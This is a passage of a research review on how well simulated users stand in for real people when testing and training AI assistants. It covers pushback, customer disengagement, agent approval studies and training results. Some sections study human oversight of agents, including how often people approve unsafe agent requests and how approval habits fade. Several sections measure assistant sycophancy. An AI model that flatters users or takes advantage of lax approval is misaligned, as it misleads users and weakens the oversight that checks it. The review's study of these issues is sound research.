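People mostly objected to being contradicted, while Luna mostly objected to mistakes, including those of the user it was playing. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, replied that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system and that the argument failed. In 10 of 20 conversations where Luna disputed an endorsement of a mistaken claim, it corrected the user's own claim, which no real user did.

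The split also explains why Luna objected to challenges and endorsements at the same overall rate. Luna objected to challenges about five percentage points more often than to endorsements when the assistant was right, and about nine points less often when it was wrong. These differences roughly cancelled out because the assistant was usually right.

But OpenAI developed both Luna and the model that judged correctness, so "wrong" partly means wrong according to OpenAI's models. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the challenges instead, both Luna and people objected about twice as often to wrong challenges as to correct ones (50% versus 25% for Luna, 27% versus 14% for people). With either judge, Luna objected to wrong challenges about twice as often as people did.

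The study has other weaknesses. Nobody randomised whether the assistant challenged or endorsed a user, and Huang found the two kinds of conversation in different ways, so they also differ in topic and date. In the largest batch found by a single search method, the gap was −8 points, with an interval that only just excluded zero. Language models assigned all the labels, using Huang's definitions. Two other models relabelled samples of 100 conversations, and with one model's labels the gap was near zero. All the conversations came from WildChat, and the challenges were unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 ordinary challenges, people pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time.

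### Two attempted fixes

One attempted fix was to show Luna three real replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna's overall rate of pushback fell to about 24%, closer to the human rate, but it still objected about equally often after challenges and endorsements. It apparently learned from the examples how often people object, but not when they do. Three randomly chosen replies worked just as well.

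The other fix told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. In 360 conversations, this raised the stance gap by 11 points and brought the effect close to the human one. Nearly all of the improvement came from wrong endorsements, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, while pushback against wrong challenges barely changed (53.7% to 52.0%). So the instruction made Luna less likely to argue against its own position, but Luna still caught mistakes when the assistant challenged it. The prompt also named the cue that Huang was measuring, so Luna may simply have followed an instruction to react to disagreement.

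### Customers who lose interest

Users can also object by leaving, which is often the easiest way. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied leaving in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and Chinese parents looking for a matchmaking service for their children. The parent paid in 793 of them. Unlike the participants in the τ-bench comparisons, these customers had their own goals and spent their own money.

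Chen picked three points in each of 374 conversations and had a simulator write the parent's next message from the conversation so far and a profile of the real parent. A language model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 to 4 (resisting, exploring, engaging, considering, deciding to buy). Simulated messages scored higher than the real ones by an average of 0.09 points for parents who eventually bought and 0.40 points for those who didn't.

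Among the parents who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of real messages showed that the parent was considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones, while 4.3% of each showed a decision to buy. Where one real parent wrote only "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much it cost. The gap in considering a purchase was largest after a sales pitch, at 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones. A team using this simulator could easily overestimate how well sales pitches work.

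Despite the title, Chen didn't measure how often customers leave. Every comparison starts from a point where the real parent did reply, so it can show that simulated parents are less reluctant than real ones, but not that they leave less often. A language model assigned the labels and no person checked them, although a model from another developer gave a similar result.

Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the error for non-buyers to +0.10 but moved buyers to −0.19. The difference between the groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. Suppose ten parents have had identical conversations so far. Five then reply that they are busy and never buy, and the other five ask about the price and later buy. Nothing in the conversation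 distinguishes the two groups, so a simulator given only the conversation can at best reply that it is busy half the time, which is too little resistance for the non-buyers and too much for the buyers.

If we weight the two groups by their real shares, the instruction reduced the average error from about +0.31 to +0.02. It may therefore have worked better than Chen thinks, though a small average error doesn't show that the simulated users lost interest at the right moments.

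### Approving and stopping agents

No published study appears to have given simulated and real users the same approval requests, or the same stop button, and compared what they do. The closest evidence comes from records of people supervising agents.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each supervised a web-browsing agent on 20 tasks and could pause it or take over at any time. One group of users let the agent run almost undisturbed. The researchers then tested whether models could predict the steps at which people intervened. GPT-4o, with only a prompt, found 22% of the interventions, and fewer than a fifth of the interventions it predicted were real. Gemma without fine-tuning found 92%, but it predicted an intervention at nearly nine steps in ten. After fine-tuning, half of the interventions Gemma predicted were real,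 but it found only 22% of those that occurred. These older models were predicting a person's behaviour rather than playing the person, but a simulated user needs much the same ability to press a stop button when people would.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested corrections more directly in *SWE-WhatIf*. They built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions, then ran one agent told to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. If a simulated user is realistic, the second agent should complete more of the work with fewer messages from the user. The second agent won 66% of comparisons when their own simulator, which tracks what the user wanted and when each request arose, played the user. It won only 51% to 56% with three earlier simulator designs, which is consistent with chance.

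One of those designs came from *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that counts the simulated user's corrections as a measure of the agent. In 96% of its replays, the simulated user at least once let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in. So simulated users can also object too little. But no real users worked with the new agents, so the experiment can't show how people would have responded to them.

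Records of real people seem to conflict on how readily they correct an AI. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), developers using Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. These developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), however, 36 programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 defects in an agent's code that the visible checks didn't catch. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

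Both can be true, because people object to the problems they notice. A count of objections leaves out the problems nobody noticed, which are the ones that make a veto fail. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but people's attention seems to fade quickly.

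People may also object less over months of use. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% at the least experienced stage to 42.4% at the most experienced, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may also come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. A simulated user that starts every conversation afresh has no history of repeated approvals.

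### What an expert objector does to a veto test

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports human error rates that fit the off-switch calculation. Eighty volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. The rates fell to 24% and 86% with a redesigned prompt that repeated the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps.

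The table shows the gain from waiting instead of acting, calculated from these rates with the earlier formula, where good plans are worth +1 and bad ones −1. The first row is for a hypothetical simulated user that catches nearly everything.

| Who decides | Bad plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Gain if 70% of plans are good | Gain if 95% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert simulated user | 98% | 2% | +0.28 | +0.03 |
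| People, redesigned prompt | 76% | 14% | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| People, conventional prompt | 45% | 8% | +0.08 | −0.06 |

With the less reliable agent, the simulated benefit of waiting would be more than three times the benefit for people using the conventional prompt. With the more reliable agent, the simulation would favour waiting when acting is better. If a bad plan does ten times as much harm, waiting becomes worthwhile again for those people even with the more reliable agent. Their gain is +0.15, but the estimate from the expert simulated user would be +0.47. A developer relying on the simulated figure would think the veto prevents far more harm than it does.

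The human rates are only a rough guide. The volunteers knew their job was to review requests and saw far more unsafe ones than most users would, so they were probably more alert, although they had nothing of their own at stake. Carelessness can't explain all of the 55%, because many violations were visible only in earlier steps that the conventional prompt didn't show. A simulated user that reads the agent's full record has an advantage over people who see only that prompt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own design, where the simulated user reads every tool call but a real developer may only skim them.

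Tests of correction may have a related problem. If a quarter of an assistant's challenges to its users were wrong, Huang's main figures imply that 44% of Luna's objections would be to wrong challenges, compared with 29% of people's. An assistant that gives way to every objection would therefore seem to have better judgment with Luna than with people. With Claude Opus 5.5's labels, the figure is 39% for both, so it is unclear whether this bias exists.

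Some researchers set rules for when a simulated user objects instead of leaving the decision to the language model. In a test from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a fixed rule determines whether the simulated user approves, declines or defers each request, and the language model only words the reply. The simulated user is sometimes unavailable, for example when asleep, so an agent can't assume anyone will answer. *MultiVerse* makes its simulated user "lazy, passive" by default and tells it to prefer silence when it is unclear whether to correct the agent.

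With a fixed rule, a researcher could set the share of bad plans that the simulated user stops, and run the test at 45%, 76% and 98%. But choosing at random which plans to stop would repeat the mistake of treating all human error as random slips. The simulated user would need to miss mainly the problems that the approval prompt doesn't reveal, and to miss more of them after a long run of safe requests.

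## Do measured results hold with real users?

Simulated users could differ from people in all these ways and still lead researchers to the right result. An assistant might succeed on the same tasks whether the user types "yeah fine" or three polite sentences. To find out, researchers can run the same assistants with real and simulated users and compare scores (how often each assistant succeeds), rankings (which assistant does best) or the effects of experimental changes. A simulator can get one of these right and another wrong.

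### Customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the assistant throughout their τ-bench study. They first tested how much its score depended on which model played the customer, running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models. The assistant's average success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only three runs per model, some of that range could be chance. Still, a researcher's choice of customer model could easily have changed the reported score by several points.

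The team then chose 18 tasks for people to attempt, balanced by difficulty. It ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six levels, from no successes to five. Each participant did two tasks from the harder levels and two from the easier ones. Eight of the nine participant groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22. Six groups were in the United States, divided by age and dialect, and the other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

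The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with the US participants. With simulated users, its rate on these tasks was 50%, simply because of how the team had chosen them. The two averages are only about five points apart, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The formula is

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

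Suppose half of the conversations are about hard tasks, on which the assistant succeeds 20% of the time with simulated users and 35% with people. The other half are about easy tasks, with success rates of 80% and 65%. The average is 50% with both kinds of user because the two gaps cancel out. They don't cancel out in the calibration error, which is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 15 points. Random errors don't cancel out there either, so a small or noisy study will show some calibration error even if the simulator is perfect.

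### Are the hardest tasks easier with people?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates an assistant's success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with US participants.

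The finding about the hardest tasks has an obvious weakness because the team chose tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, then used those same runs for the simulated success rates in the comparison. Some tasks fail five times by chance. If an assistant's true success rate on a task is 30.8%, it will still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time. New simulated runs would therefore probably have succeeded more often, but the study reports none with the original prompt.

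We can roughly estimate what fresh runs would have shown. If every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after k successes in five runs is (k + 1)/7.

| Simulated successes | Rate used in the study | Expected rate in fresh simulated runs | Rate with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

Selection may therefore account for nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks, but it explains very little of the shortfall at the 60% level, because those tasks weren't at an extreme to begin with.

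Chance could explain more of the gap between simulated and human results, because each level has only three tasks and 15 simulated runs. On the same assumption, the true simulated success rate could plausibly be from about 37% to 77% at the 60% level, and as high as 30% at the bottom level. The human results are near the edge of each range. Seshadri and colleagues also singled out these two levels because their gaps were the largest of the six, which makes chance a more likely explanation.

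A later test shows how unstable the levels are. The team told the simulated user to be polite only once or twice per conversation and reran the 18 tasks. Eleven moved to a different level, which the team interprets as sensitivity to the prompt. But if we again assume that all success rates were equally likely, five new runs with an unchanged prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

With three tasks per level and the same five runs used for selection and comparison, even a simulated user that matched people perfectly would typically show a calibration error of about 11 points, give or take six. The 15.1-point error for US participants is within that range, so it is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears. A fresh set of simulated runs would be an inexpensive way to improve the estimate.

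### One simulated customer for everybody

The differences between groups of people are more convincing. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors for the two groups were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the second figure comes from the group of 22.

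The difference between the dialects remained clear in a statistical model that adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the team recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so dialect may not be the only cause. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

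Both dialect groups were compared with the same simulated results, so the larger calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English mostly reflects the assistant's lower success with them. It shows that one simulated score can't represent both groups, but not that the simulator tried to imitate these speakers and failed. The assistant also took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong replacement item, in 39.0% of tasks with these speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. Asking a question before acting might catch some of these mistakes, so the value of asking could also differ between the groups.

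Telling the simulator where its user comes from had mixed results. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai raised the assistant's success rate from 50% to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% with Indian participants, but lowered the calibration error for India by 7.9 points. A similar change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points. The team had regrouped the tasks after each change, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance.

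Similar scores can also hide different reasons for failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who was at fault:

| At fault | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| User | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

If this is right, an assistant that became better at spotting confused customers would improve its results more with real users than with simulated ones. But teams seem to differ a lot in what they blame for failures. τ-bench, for example, attributes very few of the failures it examined to the simulated user.

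### A robot that asks which doughnut

The most direct test of an assistant that asks questions comes from robotics. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a household robot that receives vague requests. For example, a robot asked to bring some snacks from the dining table might find bread and two doughnuts, and ask which the user would like. They compared a simulated user, played by Gemini, with a person on 50 such tasks from their benchmark, which runs in a simulated house.

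The person's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's averaged 30.2, but the robot succeeded 27 times with the person and 29 times with the simulated user. The small drop with the person came mainly from answers that didn't fully distinguish the right object from similar ones nearby. So a simulator can give answers seven times as long as a person's and still produce a similar score, at least when a few words are enough to identify an object.

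However, 50 episodes with each user can't rule out a large difference. The success rates are 54% and 58%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.54 × 0.46/50 + 0.58 × 0.42/50) ≈ 0.099

The 95% confidence interval runs from 23 points worse with the person to 15 points better. The interval might be narrower if it accounted for both users having the same tasks, but calculating that would require knowing which tasks succeeded with one user and failed with the other. The team would have needed about 750 episodes with each user to reduce the margin of error to five points without pairing the results by task.

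Mi and colleagues also describe the human side as "a real human user", in the singular. More episodes with the same person would make the estimate for that person more precise, but wouldn't show how much people vary.

In a separate check of 50 simulated answers, 47 were accurate and detailed enough, two were too vague and one was wrong. The team reports no similar check of the person's answers, so we can't compare the two error rates.

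The gap was wider for some groups in the τ-bench study, where the assistant succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because an absolute score from simulated users can differ this much from the score with a particular group of people, it isn't enough to show that an assistant meets a fixed standard, such as completing 70% of requests correctly.

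### Rankings of assistants

A ranking can stay correct even if an error raises or lowers every assistant's score by the same amount. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimulatorArena* with 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants. Some workers asked for help with a mathematics problem, others asked for help writing a document, and all rated the assistant from 1 to 10 afterwards. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations and also rated the assistants.

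In the main result, human and simulated ratings correlate at about 0.7 or higher on both kinds of task. That figure comes from 27 averages, each for one assistant at one level of difficulty or with one type of document. The agreement looks quite different when ratings are compared by single conversation or by whole assistant. The table shows the range across all the simulator versions that Dou and colleagues tested. A value of 1 means human and simulated ratings give the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

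| What the correlation compares | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.24–0.38 | 0.25–0.34 |
| 27 group averages | 0.55–0.77 | 0.26–0.71 |
| Nine assistants | 0.85–0.97 | 0.17–0.47 |

For tutoring, the simulators' ranking of the assistants matched people's ranking very closely. The match was poor for documents, largely because people gave seven of the nine assistants similar average ratings, between 8.45 and 8.82. With about 50 conversations per assistant, the order of those seven is mostly noise. A correlation based on the size of the differences, rather than just the order, was between 0.86 and 0.96, probably because the simulators also gave low ratings to the assistants that people clearly disliked.

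Making the simulator more realistic didn't necessarily improve its ranking of the assistants. In tutoring, adding a profile of how each student interacted raised the correlation across the 27 averages from 0.61 to 0.77, but the correlation across the nine assistants fell from 0.97 to 0.88. That fall may mean nothing with so few assistants, but a researcher who only wanted to rank them had no evident need for the profiles.

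The profiles only modestly improved the simulator's predictions of whether a particular student would reach the right answer. Its score rose from 0.61 to 0.67 on a measure that averages accuracy for right and wrong answers, where 1 is perfect.

*PRISM-X* found a similar contrast between groups and individuals. In this study, 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four unnamed assistants, then ranked them. Two had been trained on people's preferences, one had information about the user in its prompt, and one was a standard model. GPT-4o simulated each participant, based on a profile from two years earlier.

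The twins that held their own conversations ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as people did. The twins that only read the participants' conversations swapped the top two, which people rated just 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale.

The twins did much worse at predicting individual participants' preferences. Twins that held their own conversations picked the participant's favourite assistant 32.3% of the time, and those that read the participant's conversations did so 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so human inconsistency can't explain most of the shortfall. A simulated user built from someone's profile may therefore be a poor guide to what that person wants, even if a thousand such users give the right average. This is a particular problem for clarification, since an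 assistant needs to ask mostly because individuals differ from the average.

Zheng and colleagues asked the 45 participants in their cooking game to rank three assistants, and report that the rankings corresponded to the benchmark's scores for interaction quality. This is weak evidence, because three assistants can be ranked in only six orders, and a random ranking would match a given order one time in six.

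*AutoSim* (2026) presents a simulator for testing search systems and compares its ranking of 12 systems with a ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. The two rankings put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.66), but the confidence interval ran from 65% to 95% (tau of 0.30 to 0.90). When the team added two more systems, the simulator ranked one of them tenth out of 14, while NIST had ranked it third.

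Simulated users can therefore usually identify assistants that people like much more or much less than the rest, but not the better of two that people like about equally. None of these rankings compared assistants that differed mainly in how often they asked questions or waited for approval, the comparison a ranking is most likely to get wrong.

### Effects on users and assistants

The PRISM-X team also compared what makes people and their twins prefer an assistant. Another model scored the assistants' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and specificity. For people, each extra point of sycophancy raised the odds of ranking an assistant first by 18%, and each extra point of specificity raised them by 33%. These effects, and the effect of longer replies, did not differ significantly for the twins. One exception was that people slightly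 favoured replies that tried to build a personal relationship, while the twins that held their own conversations did not.

Huang cites this study as a case where participants and their twins had similar slopes, meaning that their preferences changed by similar amounts. That is fair for most of these traits. But the researchers didn't randomise the traits, so sycophantic replies may have differed from others in ways that also influenced the rankings. A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large enough to matter.

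The team did randomise the order of the assistants, and here the twins reacted very differently from people.

| Share of first-place rankings | Assistant shown first | Assistant shown last |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Twins reading the participants' conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Twins holding their own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

People saw the four conversations side by side, while the twins received them one after another as text, which probably explains much of this bias. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring any one assistant on average. In a deference experiment, though, an assistant might ask the user to choose from a list of options. If the hidden goal didn't settle the choice, a simulated user with the same bias would tend to pick the first option, and the assistant would seem to have learned a preference that came from the order of its own list.

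The study also tracked sycophancy from one message to the next. Simulated users were far more sycophantic than people, with an average score of 3.41 compared with 1.18. But when an assistant's score rose by one point, the score of the user's next message rose by 0.057 points in both groups. The simulation therefore got the assistant's effect on users about right, even though it greatly overstated how sycophantic users are.

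The simulations did not reproduce how a user's sycophancy affects the assistant's. For each additional point of sycophancy in a person's message, the assistant became 0.151 points more sycophantic, but with simulated users it became 0.084 points less sycophantic. An experiment on whether assistants give in to their users could therefore mislead researchers even if the simulated user reacts realistically, because the assistant may respond differently to a user who is already much too agreeable.

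The τ-bench study gives another reason not to take the size of a simulated effect literally. Success with US participants rose by only about eight points between the 0% and 60% difficulty levels, while the expected difference for simulated users is about 43 points, even after correcting for selection. These are differences between tasks, and differences between assistants might carry over better to real users, but the results suggest that a large improvement with simulated users could be small with real people.

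Effects therefore have the weakest support of the three. Simulated users reproduced some of people's preferences about replies, matched people very poorly on the order of presentation, and came closer to people's reactions in some conversations than in others. None of these comparisons measured the effect of asking a question or waiting for approval. Measuring it would require an experiment that tests two versions of an assistant, one that asks and one that acts, with both people and simulated users.

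Such an experiment would have to be large. Mi and colleagues' comparison had 50 episodes with each kind of user, all using a robot that could ask. If they had added another 50 with each using a robot that couldn't, the margin of error on the difference between the human and simulated effects would have been about 27 points. Reducing it to five points would take nearly 1,500 episodes in each of the four conditions, or fewer if the researchers gave every condition the same tasks and compared the results task by task.

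## Do assistants trained on simulated users help real people?

A simulated user that represents people poorly in a test can still be useful for training an assistant, as long as the assistant learns habits that also work with people. Researchers can check this by having people use the trained assistant. Two careful studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to disagree. In one, an assistant that had practised with a prompted simulator clearly helped people. In the other, people liked such an assistant no better than the untrained version, and only practice with a trained simulator led to an improvement.

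### Learning which details to ask about

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained an assistant to ask what a picture should contain before an image generator draws it. The researchers had a language model split detailed descriptions of photographs into 20 to 45 facts each. They hid 1 to 15 of these facts, and the model rewrote the rest as a short request. One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole but left out eight facts, including the black horse and buggy on the sign.

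The prompted simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had the full description. It had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked, and to say it had no preference if the description didn't cover the question. If a question was too open-ended, it was supposed to reply "Ask me about one specific thing." Afterwards, the assistant, Qwen3-8B, wrote a complete description for the image generator. A judge checked this text for each hidden fact, for example whether the sign was weathered, and the reward was

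recovery = hidden facts in the final description / all hidden facts

For each request in a training batch, the assistant held 32 conversations, and the training favoured those that recovered more than the average of the 32. Because each conversation was compared only with others about the same request, the assistant was rewarded for asking good questions rather than for getting an easy picture.

The researchers then tested the assistant on 78 new requests, allowing one question per hidden fact. Recovery rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, recovery was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guesses.

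The trained assistant was less good at deciding how many questions to ask. When it could choose when to stop, it asked fewer questions and recovered less. This isn't surprising, because it had never chosen the number of questions during training.

### What happened with people

In the preregistered human study, 76 people each completed six rounds (456 in total), three with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one. In each round, they saw a photograph that stayed on the screen throughout, wrote their own request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The generator drew one image at the end, and participants expected a bonus for matching the photograph closely.

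The researchers measured similarity, with a maximum of 1, using a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers. The gains in the table show how much closer the final result was than the participant's first request, or an image generated from it.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
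| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant's images were closer to the target, and people finished sooner. They answered fewer questions but read and wrote more words, so it isn't clear that the conversations felt easier. The study didn't measure whether people noticed or cared about the improvement in the images.

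The researchers' main estimates of the trained assistant's advantage are 0.034 for descriptions and 0.014 for images. These are larger than the simple differences in the table because they compare rounds with the same number of answers. But training changed the number of answers, so the simple differences are a better guide to what people gained per round.

The same measures suggest that simulation greatly overstated the benefit. With a patient simulated user, training improved the similarity of descriptions by 0.157 and of images by 0.050. With people, the improvements were about a ninth and a seventh as large. One likely reason is that people's own requests left out less information. Their median length was 74 words, while the simulated requests were one to three sentences long.

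Training also changed the kind of question the assistant asked. The untrained assistant often asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statue was Greek or Roman. The trained one was more likely to ask what the background should include, and people replied with fuller descriptions and less hedging.

This success may have depended partly on the simulated user's tendency to reveal several facts at once, despite instructions to give only one per answer. This rewarded the assistant for asking about a whole topic. If the simulator had followed its instructions, the assistant might have learned to ask narrower questions that would have helped people less.

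### When people stop answering

The researchers also trained a second assistant with an impatient simulated user. If the assistant can ask at most B questions, the chance that this user answers no more than b of them is

P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^α, with α = 1.5

where p is the number of questions the user answers. If α were 1, every stopping point would be equally likely. A value of 1.5 makes later stopping points more likely. With a limit of ten questions, the user stops after the first answer about 3% of the time, answers all ten about 15% of the time, and gives 6.5 answers on average.

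The researchers expected training with impatient simulated users to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but it brought no clear benefit. When tested with impatient simulated users, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden facts, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

The design offers some likely explanations. Even patient users stopped after as many questions as there were hidden facts, and the assistant never knew that number, so it already had a reason to ask good questions early. The reward also counted every fact equally, so the assistant gained nothing extra by asking about the most important ones first. Because the impatient user's stopping point was random, the assistant couldn't learn to keep the user's interest by asking better questions.

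Real people stopped sooner than the formula predicts. With the study's limit of 15 questions, the formula predicts that people will give about 9.5 answers on average and that only 19% of rounds will end within five. In the study, people gave an average of 2.81 or 4.90 answers, depending on the assistant, and at least three quarters of rounds ended within five. Some people answered no questions, which the formula doesn't allow.

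More importantly, the formula sets the user's patience before the conversation begins, so it predicts the same number of answers for a good assistant as for a bad one. People stopped sooner with the better assistant. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. Alternatively, the longer questions may have tired them, since their answers were also about 17 words longer on average. The study can't separate these explanations.

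The researchers propose making a simulated user's patience depend on how much useful information it hasn't yet shared. This would probably be more realistic, but a simulated user that knows exactly which facts are missing could stop at a better time than a person would. The human participants left out details even with the photograph in front of them.

### One assistant and several training partners

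*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh and colleagues, tests the choice of simulator more directly. The team trained copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same method and reward, and changed only the simulated user. Two language models scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10 for the assistant's helpfulness, and the average was the reward.

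All the main simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- a prompted simulator that wrote every message, starting from a short summary of what the user wanted;
- a prompted simulator that took over after a real user's opening message;
- a version of the second simulator that also received a random personality, such as being impatient or making typing errors;
- a trained simulator, fine-tuned on WildChat, that also took over after a real opening message.

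The basic prompt told the model to be vague at first, put in little effort and sometimes make mistakes, so it was more careful than a simple request to act like a person.

For the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

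| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with the basic prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Practised with the trained simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Practised with the trained simulator, against the basic prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

This is good evidence that the choice of simulator affected how much people benefited. Fine-tuning may not have been the only cause, because the trained simulator, unlike the basic prompted one, also started from real opening messages.

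A separate test on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real chats, helps to fill this gap. Language models from other developers judged the replies. The assistant from the trained simulator won 60.0% of comparisons with the assistant from the prompted simulator that had real openings, and 58.5% with the one whose simulator also had random personalities. Real openings and varied personalities therefore helped, but fine-tuning seems to have helped further. WildBench may somewhat favour the trained simulator, since its tasks and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat users.

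The advantage over the basic prompted simulator was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points on a checklist of what a good reply should contain. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on solving the problem, while creative writing depends more on following what the user wants.

Using newer and larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, as the prompted simulator did not significantly improve the assistant. But the assistant that practised with a trained simulator of 32 billion parameters beat the one that practised with the 14-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time.

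### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

The team also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One was a second trained simulator, based on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The table shows the average reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Practised with the basic prompted simulator | Practised with real openings and personalities | Practised with the trained simulator |
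|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real openings and personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Testing only with the basic prompted simulator would have missed the problem, because the assistants from the two kinds of training scored almost the same on it. With either trained simulator, their scores were about ten points apart. The assistants ranked in the same order as in the human results, so testing with an unfamiliar simulator gave a useful warning.

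Evaluation with the trained simulators was still too optimistic about the assistant from basic prompted training. That assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with both trained simulators, but people had no clear preference between the two assistants. The human study covered only writing, which may account for some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the judges that produced the scores in this table had also provided the reward in training, so using a new simulator can't reveal that an assistant has learned to please those judges.

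### A prompted simulator that did help with writing

Prompted simulators have also produced a positive result. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with GPT-4o-mini prompted to act as the user, and it did better with real people than the untrained version did. Suh and colleagues later borrowed the basic simulator prompt and much of the human study's design from *CollabLLM*.

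The CollabLLM method values each reply by its likely effect on the rest of the conversation. It simulates several continuations and calculates

value of a reply = average of (task score − length penalty + engagement rating)

Judging a reply by the conversation that follows can favour asking a question over answering right away. In one example, a simulated user requested a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also removed common words, which the user didn't want. Another asked how the function should work. A judge rating only the helpfulness of the two replies preferred the code because it seemed more complete. After a few more simulated turns, the question scored higher because it led to the right function.

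On simulated tasks in writing, coding and mathematics, the trained assistant's task scores were on average 18.5% better than the best untrained alternative's, and its interactivity ratings were 46.3% better. These improvements are relative, so in mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.
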